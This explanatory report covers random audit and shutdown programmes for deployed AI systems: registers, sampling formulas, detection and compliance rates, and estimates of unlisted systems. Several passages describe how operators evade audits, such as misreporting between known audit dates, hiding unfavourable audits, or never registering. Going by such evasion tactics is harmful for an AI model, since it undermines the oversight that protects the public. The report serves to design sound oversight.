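# Random audits and shutdowns of deployed AI systems when compliance is imperfect

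## What a random audit and shutdown programme does

A random audit and shutdown programme polices AI systems that are already in use. A public authority keeps a list of these systems, picks some at random, and tests them. If a system fails, the authority orders its operator to stop running it until the authority's conditions are met. Most systems go untested in any one round, and some that fail keep running because their operators disobey the order.

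Authorities have reason to examine AI systems after release because testing beforehand misses a good deal. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the data a system receives shift over time, users change their behaviour in response to its output, and people find uses nobody planned for, as with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, warns that an audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model and the software around it.

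Of the AI incidents that *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyses, 57.5% involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, largely in reaction to the harm, while only 9.4% showed continuous monitoring. A case becomes an incident only when somebody notices it, so these figures leave out faulty systems whose harm went unseen, and random audits can reach those systems.

### The parties, the unit and the steps

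The developer trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it for some purpose, and may also be the developer. If a hospital runs a triage assistant on a software company's model, the hospital is the operator. The authority draws the sample, arranges the tests and issues the orders.

In the European Union, market surveillance authorities and, for some matters, the AI Office fill the authority's role. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), these bodies may evaluate AI systems that present risks, require corrections, have a system withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. In some circumstances they can also ask third parties to restrict the interfaces through which people reach the system. A random programme would need much the same powers but would select systems differently. An evaluation that starts from a known risk is a targeted audit, in which the authority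 chooses the target because of a complaint, an incident or a risk score. In a random audit, the authority draws the target from a list by chance alone, and every entry on the list has a known probability of selection.

Each entry is an instance, meaning one running deployment of an AI model, such as a hosted service, an agent (a system that takes actions on its own) or a copy inside a device. Several instances can share one model version. For short-lived agents, the workable unit for inspection is the standing deployment that launches them. As *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes, an agent may exist only for a single task, and an inspector who comes once a quarter can do little with a unit that lasts seconds. Specialists in agent identity use a narrower definition. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as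 an agent's software and model at run time together with its particular state, memory and history, so a copy is a new instance and so is each run of a short-lived agent, even one that lasts seconds. This definition suits their purpose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), for example, proposes an identifier for each agent instance partly so that someone can act against the particular agent causing harm.

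A hazardous system is an instance that would fail the safety standard under a perfect test. Real tests are imperfect, and so is everything else in the programme, which is why most of the steps in a round come with a number attached:

1. The authority draws up or updates its list. The listed share (L) is the fraction of deployed instances that appear on it.
2. It draws a random sample from the list. Coverage (c) is the fraction of listed instances it inspects in one round.
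3. Inspectors test each instance in the sample.
4. They flag the ones that fail. Sensitivity (s) is the probability that the test flags a hazardous system it inspects, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a sound one.
5. The authority orders a suspension: the operator must stop running or offering the instance, or the developer the whole model version, until it meets stated conditions. "Shutdown" means the same order carried out.
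6. The authority checks whether the system has stopped. The compliance rate (k) is the fraction of suspension orders that actually stop the system.
7. It draws a new sample and starts again.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a similar scheme inside AI laboratories, in which auditors would question researchers to check whether they understand the work AI has produced for them. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work, and a unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. If the audit meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed. A programme for deployed systems needs a version of this last rule, because otherwise an operator with a bad system would do better to refuse the inspection than to fail it.

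### Why the authority draws by lot

No authority can test everything. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports of advanced technology, makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use the goods, against millions of controlled items, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. An authority with few inspections has to sample, but it doesn't have to sample at random. It could inspect the systems that draw the most complaints, and regulators often do something like that. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes. Five covered everyone, four chose targets by risk or complaints, three were voluntary, and only one, for telecommunications equipment already on the US market, chose targets at random.

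Complaints are useful to inspectors. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But they also cite evidence that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city hotlines, so an inspector who relies on complaints will tend to miss harm to people who do not complain. Complaints are harder to rely on for AI because people often do not know an algorithm is involved.

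One advantage of choosing systems by lottery rather than from a list of suspects is that operators cannot easily predict the selection. In simulations in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a company that misreported only between audits always escaped detection when it knew the audit dates, and auditors always caught it when the dates were random and private. The simulated company follows a fixed script, so this result illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often real companies behave that way. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that people prepare for inspectors. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found that patients at 205 hospitals in England rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

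The other advantage of random selection is that the proportion of hazardous systems in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the proportion on the whole list. Suppose 5% of 9,000 listed systems are hazardous and the authority inspects 1,800 of them. The sample will contain about 90 hazardous systems, and a test that catches 80% of them will flag about 72, or 4% of the sample. Dividing 4% by 0.8 recovers the 5%, with a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. False alarms need a separate correction, and the estimate covers only systems on the list. The same calculation doesn't work for a sample of systems that people complained about, because nobody knows how much more likely hazardous systems are to draw complaints. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want some of their audits to be random, so that auditors can follow trends, and let auditors choose the rest based on signs of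 trouble.

### How much one round removes

For the programme to stop a hazardous system, four things have to happen in turn. The system has to be on the list, the draw has to pick it, the test has to flag it, and the operator has to switch it off. The chance of all four is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the chain:

share of hazardous systems stopped in one round = L × c × s × k

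Suppose 500 of 10,000 deployed systems (5%) are hazardous. The list covers 90% of systems, the authority inspects 20% of the listed ones each quarter, the test detects 80% of the hazardous systems inspected, and operators obey 70% of suspension orders. On average, 450 of the 500 hazardous systems would be listed, and in the first quarter 90 would be inspected, 72 detected and about 50 suspended.

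| Stage | Probability | Hazardous systems that get this far | Hazardous systems lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | – | 500 | – |
| On the list | L = 0.9 | 450 | 50 |
| In the sample | c = 0.2 | 90 | 360 |
| Flagged by the test | s = 0.8 | 72 | 18 |
| Switched off | k = 0.7 | about 50 | about 22 |

So one quarter's audits stop about 50 of the 500, or 10%. The other 450 keep running, and four in five of those were on the list but were not drawn.

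This calculation is elementary probability with starting numbers assumed for illustration, and it does not come from the literature. Nobody seems to have published a model of the whole chain for AI, from the list to the shutdown. The nearest formula is in Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and has an 80% chance of spotting a defect in each one inspected. The chance of catching any given defect in one audit is coverage times sensitivity, or 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32, which they then compound over successive audits. Their formula has no term for safeguards missing from the auditor's list or for orders that the company ignores.

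Other models each cover one part of the problem. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) examines how testing can fail to track the dangers of AI models over time. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models the deletion of people's data from a trained model, one kind of compliance, as a game in which the auditor chooses how hard to look and the operator chooses how thoroughly to comply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calculates sample sizes for a treaty on AI chips. If there are 2.5 billion chips in the world and a violation uses 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it.

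That last figure is the number of inspections that makes finding at least one bad item likely. It is easy to confuse with the figure in the table, which measures something different. Bodkin and colleagues do the same calculation for their audits and find that if 5% of the work would fail, 90 random audits give a 99% chance of hitting at least one failure. The authority in the example makes 1,800 inspections, so it is practically certain to find hazardous systems every quarter, but it still leaves nine in ten of them running. Finding violations in every round therefore shows that an authority's test can detect some violations, but shows very little about how much hazard remains.

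The lottery gives hazardous and sound systems on the list the same chance of inspection, but nothing guarantees that hazardous systems are listed as often as sound ones. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that a control which covers only the agents it was told about covers the compliant ones. If 200 of the 500 hazardous systems were off the list instead of 50, the listed share in the formula would be 0.6, and the round would stop about 34 systems. The compliance rate could also be lower for hazardous systems, because the operators with the most to hide may be the least likely to obey. The formula also counts every system equally, so a chatbot with a million users counts the same as a copy in one device.

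### What follows from multiplying

Because the four factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. If the authority inspected 40% of the list instead of 20%, it would stop about 100 hazardous systems. In the example, only coverage can double, because the other three factors are already above one half. A complete list would raise the total to 56, a perfect test to 63, and full obedience to 72.

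The same proportional increase in compliance or coverage adds the same number of shutdowns. Raising compliance from 70% to 77% adds as many as raising coverage from 20% to 22%, which takes 180 more inspections a quarter. The authority should choose between them by cost. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an auditor should improve detection or targeting rather than add auditors, because automated checks raise detection at almost no cost. They may be right about the cost, but a detection rate of 0.8 leaves little room for improvement. A perfect test would raise their figure of 0.32 to 0.40, while inspecting twice as many safeguards would raise it to 0.64.

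The product also can't exceed its smallest factor. With coverage at 20%, the programme would stop only 100 of the 500 systems, even with a perfect list, a perfect test and perfect obedience. If operators obeyed only one order in ten, the authority would stop no more than 50, even if it inspected every system in the country. With the example's figures, it would stop 252, about half, by inspecting the entire list, because the other three factors multiply to 0.504.

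New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, illustrates how a link can fail in practice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised, among other things, its poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city does not run a lottery, but inaccurate reviews have the same effect as a low s, and doing more of them would have compensated only in proportion to their number.

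### Removal, deterrence and learning

The formula counts the hazardous systems that a round switches off, an effect this section calls removal. A programme can also reduce harm in two ways that the formula leaves out.

Deterrence can affect operators that inspectors never visit. An operator may fix a system in advance if it thinks an inspection is possible and a suspension would be costly. Suppose the prospect of audits led operators to repair 100 of the 500 hazardous systems before the draw. The round would then stop 10% of the remaining 400, or about 40, and the programme would have dealt with 140 hazards instead of 50. The number of shutdowns would have fallen from 50 to 40, so a count of shutdowns is a poor measure of success. Nobody knows how strong this effect is for AI operators. Bodkin and colleagues expect their own audits to have such an effect, based on a 1996 experiment in which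 people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automation. A company deciding whether to repair a product is a rather different case, and its choice will depend heavily on the penalty.

Because software is copied, when an inspector traces a fault in one instance to the model version, the authority learns about every other instance of that version, including those it did not sample. Suppose 20 of the hazardous systems share one such fault. Each has a 14.4% chance (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) of being on the list, in the sample and flagged, so the chance that at least one is flagged is about 96%. Removing systems one at a time would stop about 2 of the 20, while an order against the whole version, at the same 70% compliance, would stop 14. The developer might also fix the version for everyone, including unlisted operators.

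One copy's failure is evidence about the others only if the fault lies in something they share, and copies of a model are less alike than units of a household appliance. Operators give them different tools and instructions. Even without those differences, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which followed AI agents through a simulated working environment in the way epidemiologists follow groups of patients, found that agents of the same model often produced different outcomes on identical tasks. One failure is therefore a good reason to test other instances of the same version immediately, without waiting for random selection, but a weaker reason to suspend them all untested. For the same reason, one copy passing an audit does not show that the others would pass.

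Suspending a system can also move harm elsewhere, because its users may switch to one that nobody has tested. The leakage rate is the new harm this causes in untested or unlisted systems, as a fraction of the harm the suspension removed. The benefit of a round can therefore be well above the 10% because of deterrence and learning, or below it because of leakage.

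## Drawing up the list of systems to inspect

The authority cannot select a system that is missing from the list, however many inspections it carries out. Compiling the list starts with deciding what counts as one entry.

### What counts as one system

For the hospital's triage assistant, the authority could list the model version it runs on, the hosted service the software company sells, the agent the hospital has set up with its own instructions and tools, or the copy on one bedside device. A failed test supports a different conclusion in each case.

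| Entry on the list | What one failure shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model itself has a fault, which probably affects most deployments of it | Whether some operators' filters or settings block the fault |
| Hosted service | The service was unsafe as customers received it that day | Whether it still is after the next update |
| Single agent | This agent fails with these tools and permissions | Whether other agents on the same model fail |
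| Device copy | This copy fails, perhaps because its software is old | Whether other copies run the same version and settings |

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, especially when the test is of a model version, because a model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave badly once an operator connects it to patient records. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one part and draw conclusions about the whole. They would audit the entire company, including its hardware and decision-making. This makes sense for the few companies that build the most capable models, but it would be very expensive for thousands of operators.

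A list of models would also not show inspectors which employers to visit under Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that a tool is covered only if the employer gives its output enough weight, for example by ranking it above every other criterion. Two employers can therefore use identical models when only one of them owes an audit.

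It is therefore better to list deployments and record the model version of each, so that inspectors can trace a shared fault. Where a register lists only versions, the authority can draw versions first and then ask each developer for its deployments, but deployments may then have unequal chances of being tested. Suppose one version runs in 1,000 deployments and another in 10. If inspectors test one deployment of each, a deployment of the rarer version is a hundred times as likely to be tested. To estimate the failure rate across all deployments, the authority must weight the two results by 1,000 and 10, or else draw versions in proportion to their number of deployments.

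### The registers that exist

China has a working register. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing there and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to an official announcement reported by Global Times. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that local offices handle registration, which is for applications that reach an already filed model through its programming interface. A filed model can therefore appear in the register once in its own right and again under every application built on it. Products already on the market must display the model's name and their filing or registration number, so an inspector can trace a faulty application to its model and then to other applications on the same model.

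The Chinese totals also show how quickly a list goes out of date. At the end of February 2026 they were 796 and 481. The combined total rose from 1,277 to 2,200 in eight months, so an authority sampling from the February list in October would have been missing at least 42% of the entries. Some of the new entries may be older services that registered late, since in April the regulator began a national campaign that targeted failures to file, among other things. The totals are also cumulative, and if they still include closed services, the authority will sometimes draw a system that no longer runs and have to replace it.

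The European Union has written the rules for a database of high-risk AI systems but has not yet opened it. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported in July that the European Commission would set up the database only in the second half of 2027. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, schools and law enforcement, as well as AI inside some regulated products.

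It is unclear whether companies already have to register their high-risk systems. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the article on registration, so on paper companies may have had to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database doesn't exist. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk also don't apply until the later dates, so a company could argue that it has nothing to register yet.

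Once the database opens, it will mostly list products rather than deployments. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, reproduces the registration article. The provider, the company that puts a system on the market, registers it. Among the organisations that use the system, only public bodies and those acting for them have to register their use. If a private employer and a city council buy the same hiring tool, only the council appears as a user. Police, migration and border systems go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers, so an authority that wanted to sample all high-risk systems would have to combine several lists.

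Older systems may never appear on the list, because the amended law applies to most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), written before the text was final, quotes a member of the European Parliament who feared that exempting older systems would encourage companies to rush out their riskiest products.

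### Who is missing

Even if everyone obeyed these rules, many systems would stay off the lists. Anyone can download and privately run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. China's rules apply to services offered to the public (Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*), so a private copy falls outside them. The developer cannot provide a customer list, and download counts are a poor substitute because one download can become a thousand running copies or none.

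The Chinese rules also exclude research and development that is not open to the public. Brundage and colleagues think audits should cover a company's internal use of its own systems, because a model can do harm without reaching customers. A model that writes code or handles security inside the company that built it is an obvious candidate. An authority would have to get a list of such systems from the company.

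A national authority can list a foreign chatbot that its residents use through a website, but it may be unable to inspect the chatbot or make the operator obey an order. Suspending a domestic competitor could even send users to the foreign chatbot. New York City has the same difficulty with hiring tools. It has power over employers in the city but not over software vendors based elsewhere, and most employers lease their tools from vendors.

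Some operators do not register. In Europe this is itself a breach, and the European Commission's *Article 83* requires the authority to order the provider to register and, if the provider still doesn't, to restrict the system or have it withdrawn. But the authority can do this only if it knows about the system. Public bodies can also leave systems unreported. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes state auditors' concern that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that count is little evidence of how many the agencies left out.

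### What happened under New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 gives some idea of how operators behave when they have to identify themselves. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools covered by the law have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results on their websites and notify applicants. This works much like a duty to register, because the employer must decide that the law applies to it and then disclose that it uses such a tool.

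For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of 511, built mainly from firms that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results lean towards professional jobs. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

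The study does not show how many of the 95% broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, and nobody outside the company can check. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. If half of the 267 employers used a tool covered by the law, about one in ten of those would have complied. If only a tenth did, the figure would be about one in two. The study can't narrow this range because no reliable count exists of employers that use these tools.

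There is better evidence that some operators hid deliberately. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. The published audits reported 386 impact ratios, which divide a tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the most favoured group. Only nine fell below 0.8, a common warning threshold in US discrimination law, yet the auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. If they are right, employers with bad results were less likely to publish, and a list made from published audits would leave out many of the systems that most needed inspection.

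The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement covered the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city never set up a central place to file audits, and reviewing posted audits cannot identify employers that published nothing. Complaints did not make up for this. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the agency.

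The European rules avoid one of these weaknesses. A provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk must still register it if the system is in a high-risk area, though the 2026 amendments shortened the entry. An authority can therefore draw a random sample of the companies that claim an exemption and check their reasons. New York has no record of such companies. But a company that never considers whether its system is high-risk will be missing from the European database as well.

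### Estimating how many systems are missing

In the running example, the authority has 9,000 systems on its list and doesn't know that another 1,000 are in use. It can estimate how many are missing with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose inspectors search websites, app stores and advertisements and find 200 unlisted systems. Over the same months, complaints name 150 unlisted systems, 60 of which the sweep has also found. The sweep therefore caught 60 out of 150, or 40%, of the systems people complained about. If it caught 40% of all unlisted systems as well, then the 200 it found are 40% of the total:

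unlisted systems ≈ 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the two sources have named 290 different systems (200 + 150 − 60), so by this estimate about 210 are still undiscovered. The estimate has a standard error of about 40 from chance alone, so the data are consistent with a total between roughly 420 and 580.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a system found in the sweep is no more and no less likely than any other to attract a complaint. In practice, popular services with public websites attract both inspectors and complaints, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the example, the true number of unlisted systems is 1,000. Suppose 500 of them are visible to the public and the other 500 run inside companies or on private machines, where neither inspectors nor the public will come across them. If the sweep finds 40% of the visible systems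 and complaints independently name 30%, that gives the example's figures of 200 in the sweep, 150 in complaints and 60 in both. The method correctly estimates the 500 visible systems but misses the other 500. The authority would calculate that its list covers 9,000 of 9,500 systems, or 95%, when it really covers 90%.

The estimate can also be too high. The overlap shrinks if inspectors skip systems that already have a complaint against them, or if staff don't notice that two names refer to one service. These matches are easy to miss among unlisted systems, which have no registration numbers to compare. Missing 15 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 667. Systems that open or close between the sweep and the complaints also reduce the overlap, so the two should cover the same short period.

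The authority controls the sweep but not who complains. If the sweep gives every unlisted system the same chance of discovery, the estimate is accurate on average even when complaints are very uneven, so inspectors should pick websites, app listings and businesses at random instead of looking where they expect to find offenders. They will still miss most private copies of open-weight models, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. Lost complaints are a smaller problem, as long as they are lost at random. If three quarters of them disappeared, as with the test calls in New York, the authority would have about 38 named systems and 15 matches. The estimate would stay near 500, but its standard error would roughly double.

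Chinese regulators already have two sources of this kind, the April campaign and a public platform for complaints about AI that they opened in June 2026. But the campaign targeted violators, and people probably complain about many of the same conspicuous services, so an estimate from the two would probably be too low.

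## Deciding how many systems to inspect and how often

In the running example, the authority draws 1,800 of its 9,000 listed systems each quarter. Whether that is the right number depends on whether the authority only wants to learn that a fault exists or wants to get most of the faulty systems out of use.

### Finding at least one failure

Suppose a fraction p of the listed systems would fail the test. One random audit turns up a pass with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all turn up passes with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

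chance of at least one failure in n audits = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the systems would fail an audit, 17 audits have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 99.2%). Bodkin and colleagues suggest a modest budget of 17 audits per quarter for AI researchers, because the loss of understanding they worry about would be widespread and one failure is enough to trigger closer scrutiny.

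Rare failures take many more audits. To reach a chosen probability t of finding one, the authority needs n = ln(1 − t) / ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| Share of systems that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When the failure rate p is small, halving it doubles the number of audits needed, so a sample that is large enough for one failure rate can be far too small for a lower one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses 96 runs for some of its checks because 90 are enough to catch an event that happens 5% of the time. If the event happens 1% of the time, there is a 38% chance that none of the 96 runs will show it.

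In the formula, p is the share of systems that the test flags, not the share that are hazardous. If 5% of systems are hazardous and the test catches 80% of them, p is 4%, and the authority needs 113 audits for a 99% chance of at least one flag, compared with 90 if the test caught them all. False alarms raise p again, but the extra flags fall on sound systems and don't help the authority find hazardous ones.

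The audits also have to be independent draws. Picking nine operators at random and testing ten systems at each would save effort, but if 5% of operators run only hazardous systems and the rest run none, those 90 audits have only a 37% chance of finding a hazardous system (1 − 0.95^9). Drawing the 90 systems one by one from the whole list raises the chance back to 99%.

### What a clean sample proves

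If all n audits come back clean, the failure rate p could still be above zero. The usual way to estimate how high it could plausibly be is to find the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance of occurring, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a paper on certifying AI deployments, gives the exact solution as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error, here 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

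If 100 random audits find no failures, the authority can put the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 300 clean audits, the bound falls to about 1%. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 3 divided by the number of audits. If the authority wants 99% confidence, it can replace the 3 with 4.6.

If all 1,800 audits in a quarter came back clean, the failure rate would be below 0.17%, or about 15 of the 9,000 listed systems. Since the test misses a fifth of hazardous systems, the bound on hazardous ones is 0.17% divided by 0.8, or about 19 systems. Clean results, however many, are no evidence about kinds of fault the test cannot detect.

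To show that fewer than 1% of systems fail, the authority needs 299 audits if none finds a failure and 473 if one does. It also has to decide the sample size before it starts, because if it stops as soon as the results look good, it will sometimes stop on a lucky run.

To keep outdated results from counting, deVadoss ties each one to a frozen configuration, meaning one model version with its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. deVadoss would withdraw the result when any of these changes or an expiry date passes. If operators updated a third of the listed systems in the month after the audits, the 0.17% bound would no longer hold for the whole list.

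### Small lists and small groups

The formula (1 − p)^n treats each draw as if the system went back on the list afterwards. In practice inspectors don't test the same system twice in a round, so each clean result makes the remaining systems slightly more suspect. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, a protocol for proving that nobody rigged a draw, give the exact version for a finite list. With N systems on the list, K of them bad, and n drawn:

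chance of at least one bad system = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n systems that can be drawn from the list, and C(N − K, n) is the number of those samples that contain no bad system.

The correction matters when the sample is a large part of the list. For the authority's 9,000 systems it is negligible, and the authority still needs 90 audits for a 99% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of them. It would also need 90 for a list of nine million. For a list of 100 systems with five bad ones, it would need only 59.

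The exact formula also shows that a lottery is bad at finding one particular system. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% draw catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but catches a lone bad item only 10% of the time. The authority in the example, with its 20% draw and imperfect test, would have a 16% chance per quarter of flagging a single exceptionally dangerous system. If it fears a few such systems more than it fears a large number of mediocre ones, it should inspect every system of the relevant type.

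Small groups raise a similar problem. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 systems, or 1%, run in hospitals. A random sample of 1,800 would include about 18 of them, and even if all 18 passed, the failure rate among hospital systems could be as high as 15%. An overall pass would not rule out a high failure rate in hospitals. If 0.5% of other systems fail and 30% of hospital systems do, the rate for the whole list is only 0.8%.

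The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the authority divides the list into groups (strata) and draws separately from each. If it draws 40 of the 90 hospital systems and all pass, it can be 95% confident that no more than four of the 90 would fail. A simple random sample would need about 4,000 audits to include 40 hospital systems. deVadoss states the general rule that, under proportional sampling, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases takes a hundred times as many audits as sampling that group separately. The authority has to pick the strata in advance, since anyone searching the results afterwards can nearly always find some small group with a bad record.

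### Repeating the draw

One round leaves most hazardous systems running, as the first table in the opening section showed, so the authority draws again every quarter. In each round, inspectors flag a given listed hazardous system with probability c × s, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The chance that it gets through m rounds is 0.84^m, so:

chance of a flag within m rounds = 1 − (1 − c × s)^m

The chance of flagging a given listed hazardous system within four quarters is 1 − 0.84^4, or about 50%, so inspectors would flag about 226 of the 450 in a year. Flagging 90% of them would take 14 quarters, or three and a half years. Inspectors would never flag the 50 unlisted hazardous systems, however long the programme runs.

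The expected time to detection is 1/(c × s) rounds, here 6.25 quarters or about 19 months. The average is longer than the one year it takes to catch half because a few systems go unflagged for a very long time. In a lottery, about 11% of listed systems (0.8^10) escape ten draws in a row.

These figures assume that repeated tests of the same system are independent, which they may not be. If 80% of hazardous systems have faults the test always catches and 20% have faults it never catches, the sensitivity is still 0.8 and the first round looks the same. But after 14 quarters the authority has flagged about 76% of the hazardous systems instead of 91%, and it will never get beyond 80%. Repeating an identical test therefore catches fewer systems than the formula predicts, and changing part of the test between rounds is an easy way to recover some of the difference.

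For a fixed number of audits a year, the number of rounds has little effect on the average wait. Twelve monthly draws of 600 and four quarterly draws of 1,800 both give an average wait of about 19 months. But monthly draws would alert the authority to a new fault up to two months sooner. Even with a test that misses a fifth of cases, 600 audits have a 99% chance of flagging at least one case of a new fault that affects 1% of the list.

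The authority could shorten the wait by rotation, inspecting each system once before inspecting any system twice. At 20% a quarter, it would get through the whole list in five quarters and flag 64% of the hazardous systems in the first year, compared with 50% for independent draws. But an operator who has just passed would know that no inspector will return for some time. The American workplace inspections described below had this drawback, because the agency took workplaces off the list for two or three years after a full inspection. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used a compromise. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each factory was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter, so no factory could rule out another visit after the first.

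Operators keep adding new systems while the audits run. In the example, audits switch off about 50 listed hazardous systems in the first quarter. If operators add 50 new ones every quarter, the total never falls unless the authority raises coverage.

### Many shallow audits or a few deep ones

So far every audit has been the same size. Suppose each takes 40 hours of staff time, so a quarter's 1,800 audits use 72,000 hours. If inspectors spent ten hours on each system instead, they could cover 7,200 systems in the same time, or 80% of the list. Because they would cover four times as many systems, they would find more hazardous ones as long as the short audit's sensitivity is above 0.2, a quarter of the full audit's 0.8. At a sensitivity of 0.3, they would flag 108 hazardous systems a quarter instead of 72. Audits of different lengths should therefore be compared by their sensitivity per hour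 of work.

This comparison makes short audits look better than they are in two ways. Short audits produce more false alarms because inspectors examine more sound systems. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the authority would wrongly flag 137 systems instead of 34, and each would lead to a second inspection or an undeserved suspension. A short audit may also be unable to reveal the worst faults. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a mathematical model of AI testing, treats test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is, because testers see only the dangers they probe for. Under this model, the better strategy is to split effort between tests near the currently estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late testers notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

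Tax inspectors use both long and short audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study done with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes how the IRS draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random and checks each almost line by line. The agency's other audits cover only particular issues and mainly target returns that look suspicious. An AI authority could do the same, with long audits for a small random sample and short ones for as many other systems as it has time for.

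### What targeting adds

Under random selection, most audits go to systems that have nothing wrong with them. In the example, that is 1,710 of the 1,800 audits each quarter. An authority with any idea of where the hazards are should be able to do better, and the best evidence on how much better comes from outside AI.

Gujarat has strict pollution limits, and its regulator can close a factory or cut off its utilities, a power much like an order to suspend an AI system. The regulator has too few inspectors and has long chosen where to send them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what would happen if it inspected more often but did not choose where the extra inspections went. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting factories to get extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. According to J-PAL, a network of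 researchers who run such experiments, this more than doubled the number of inspections in the first group.

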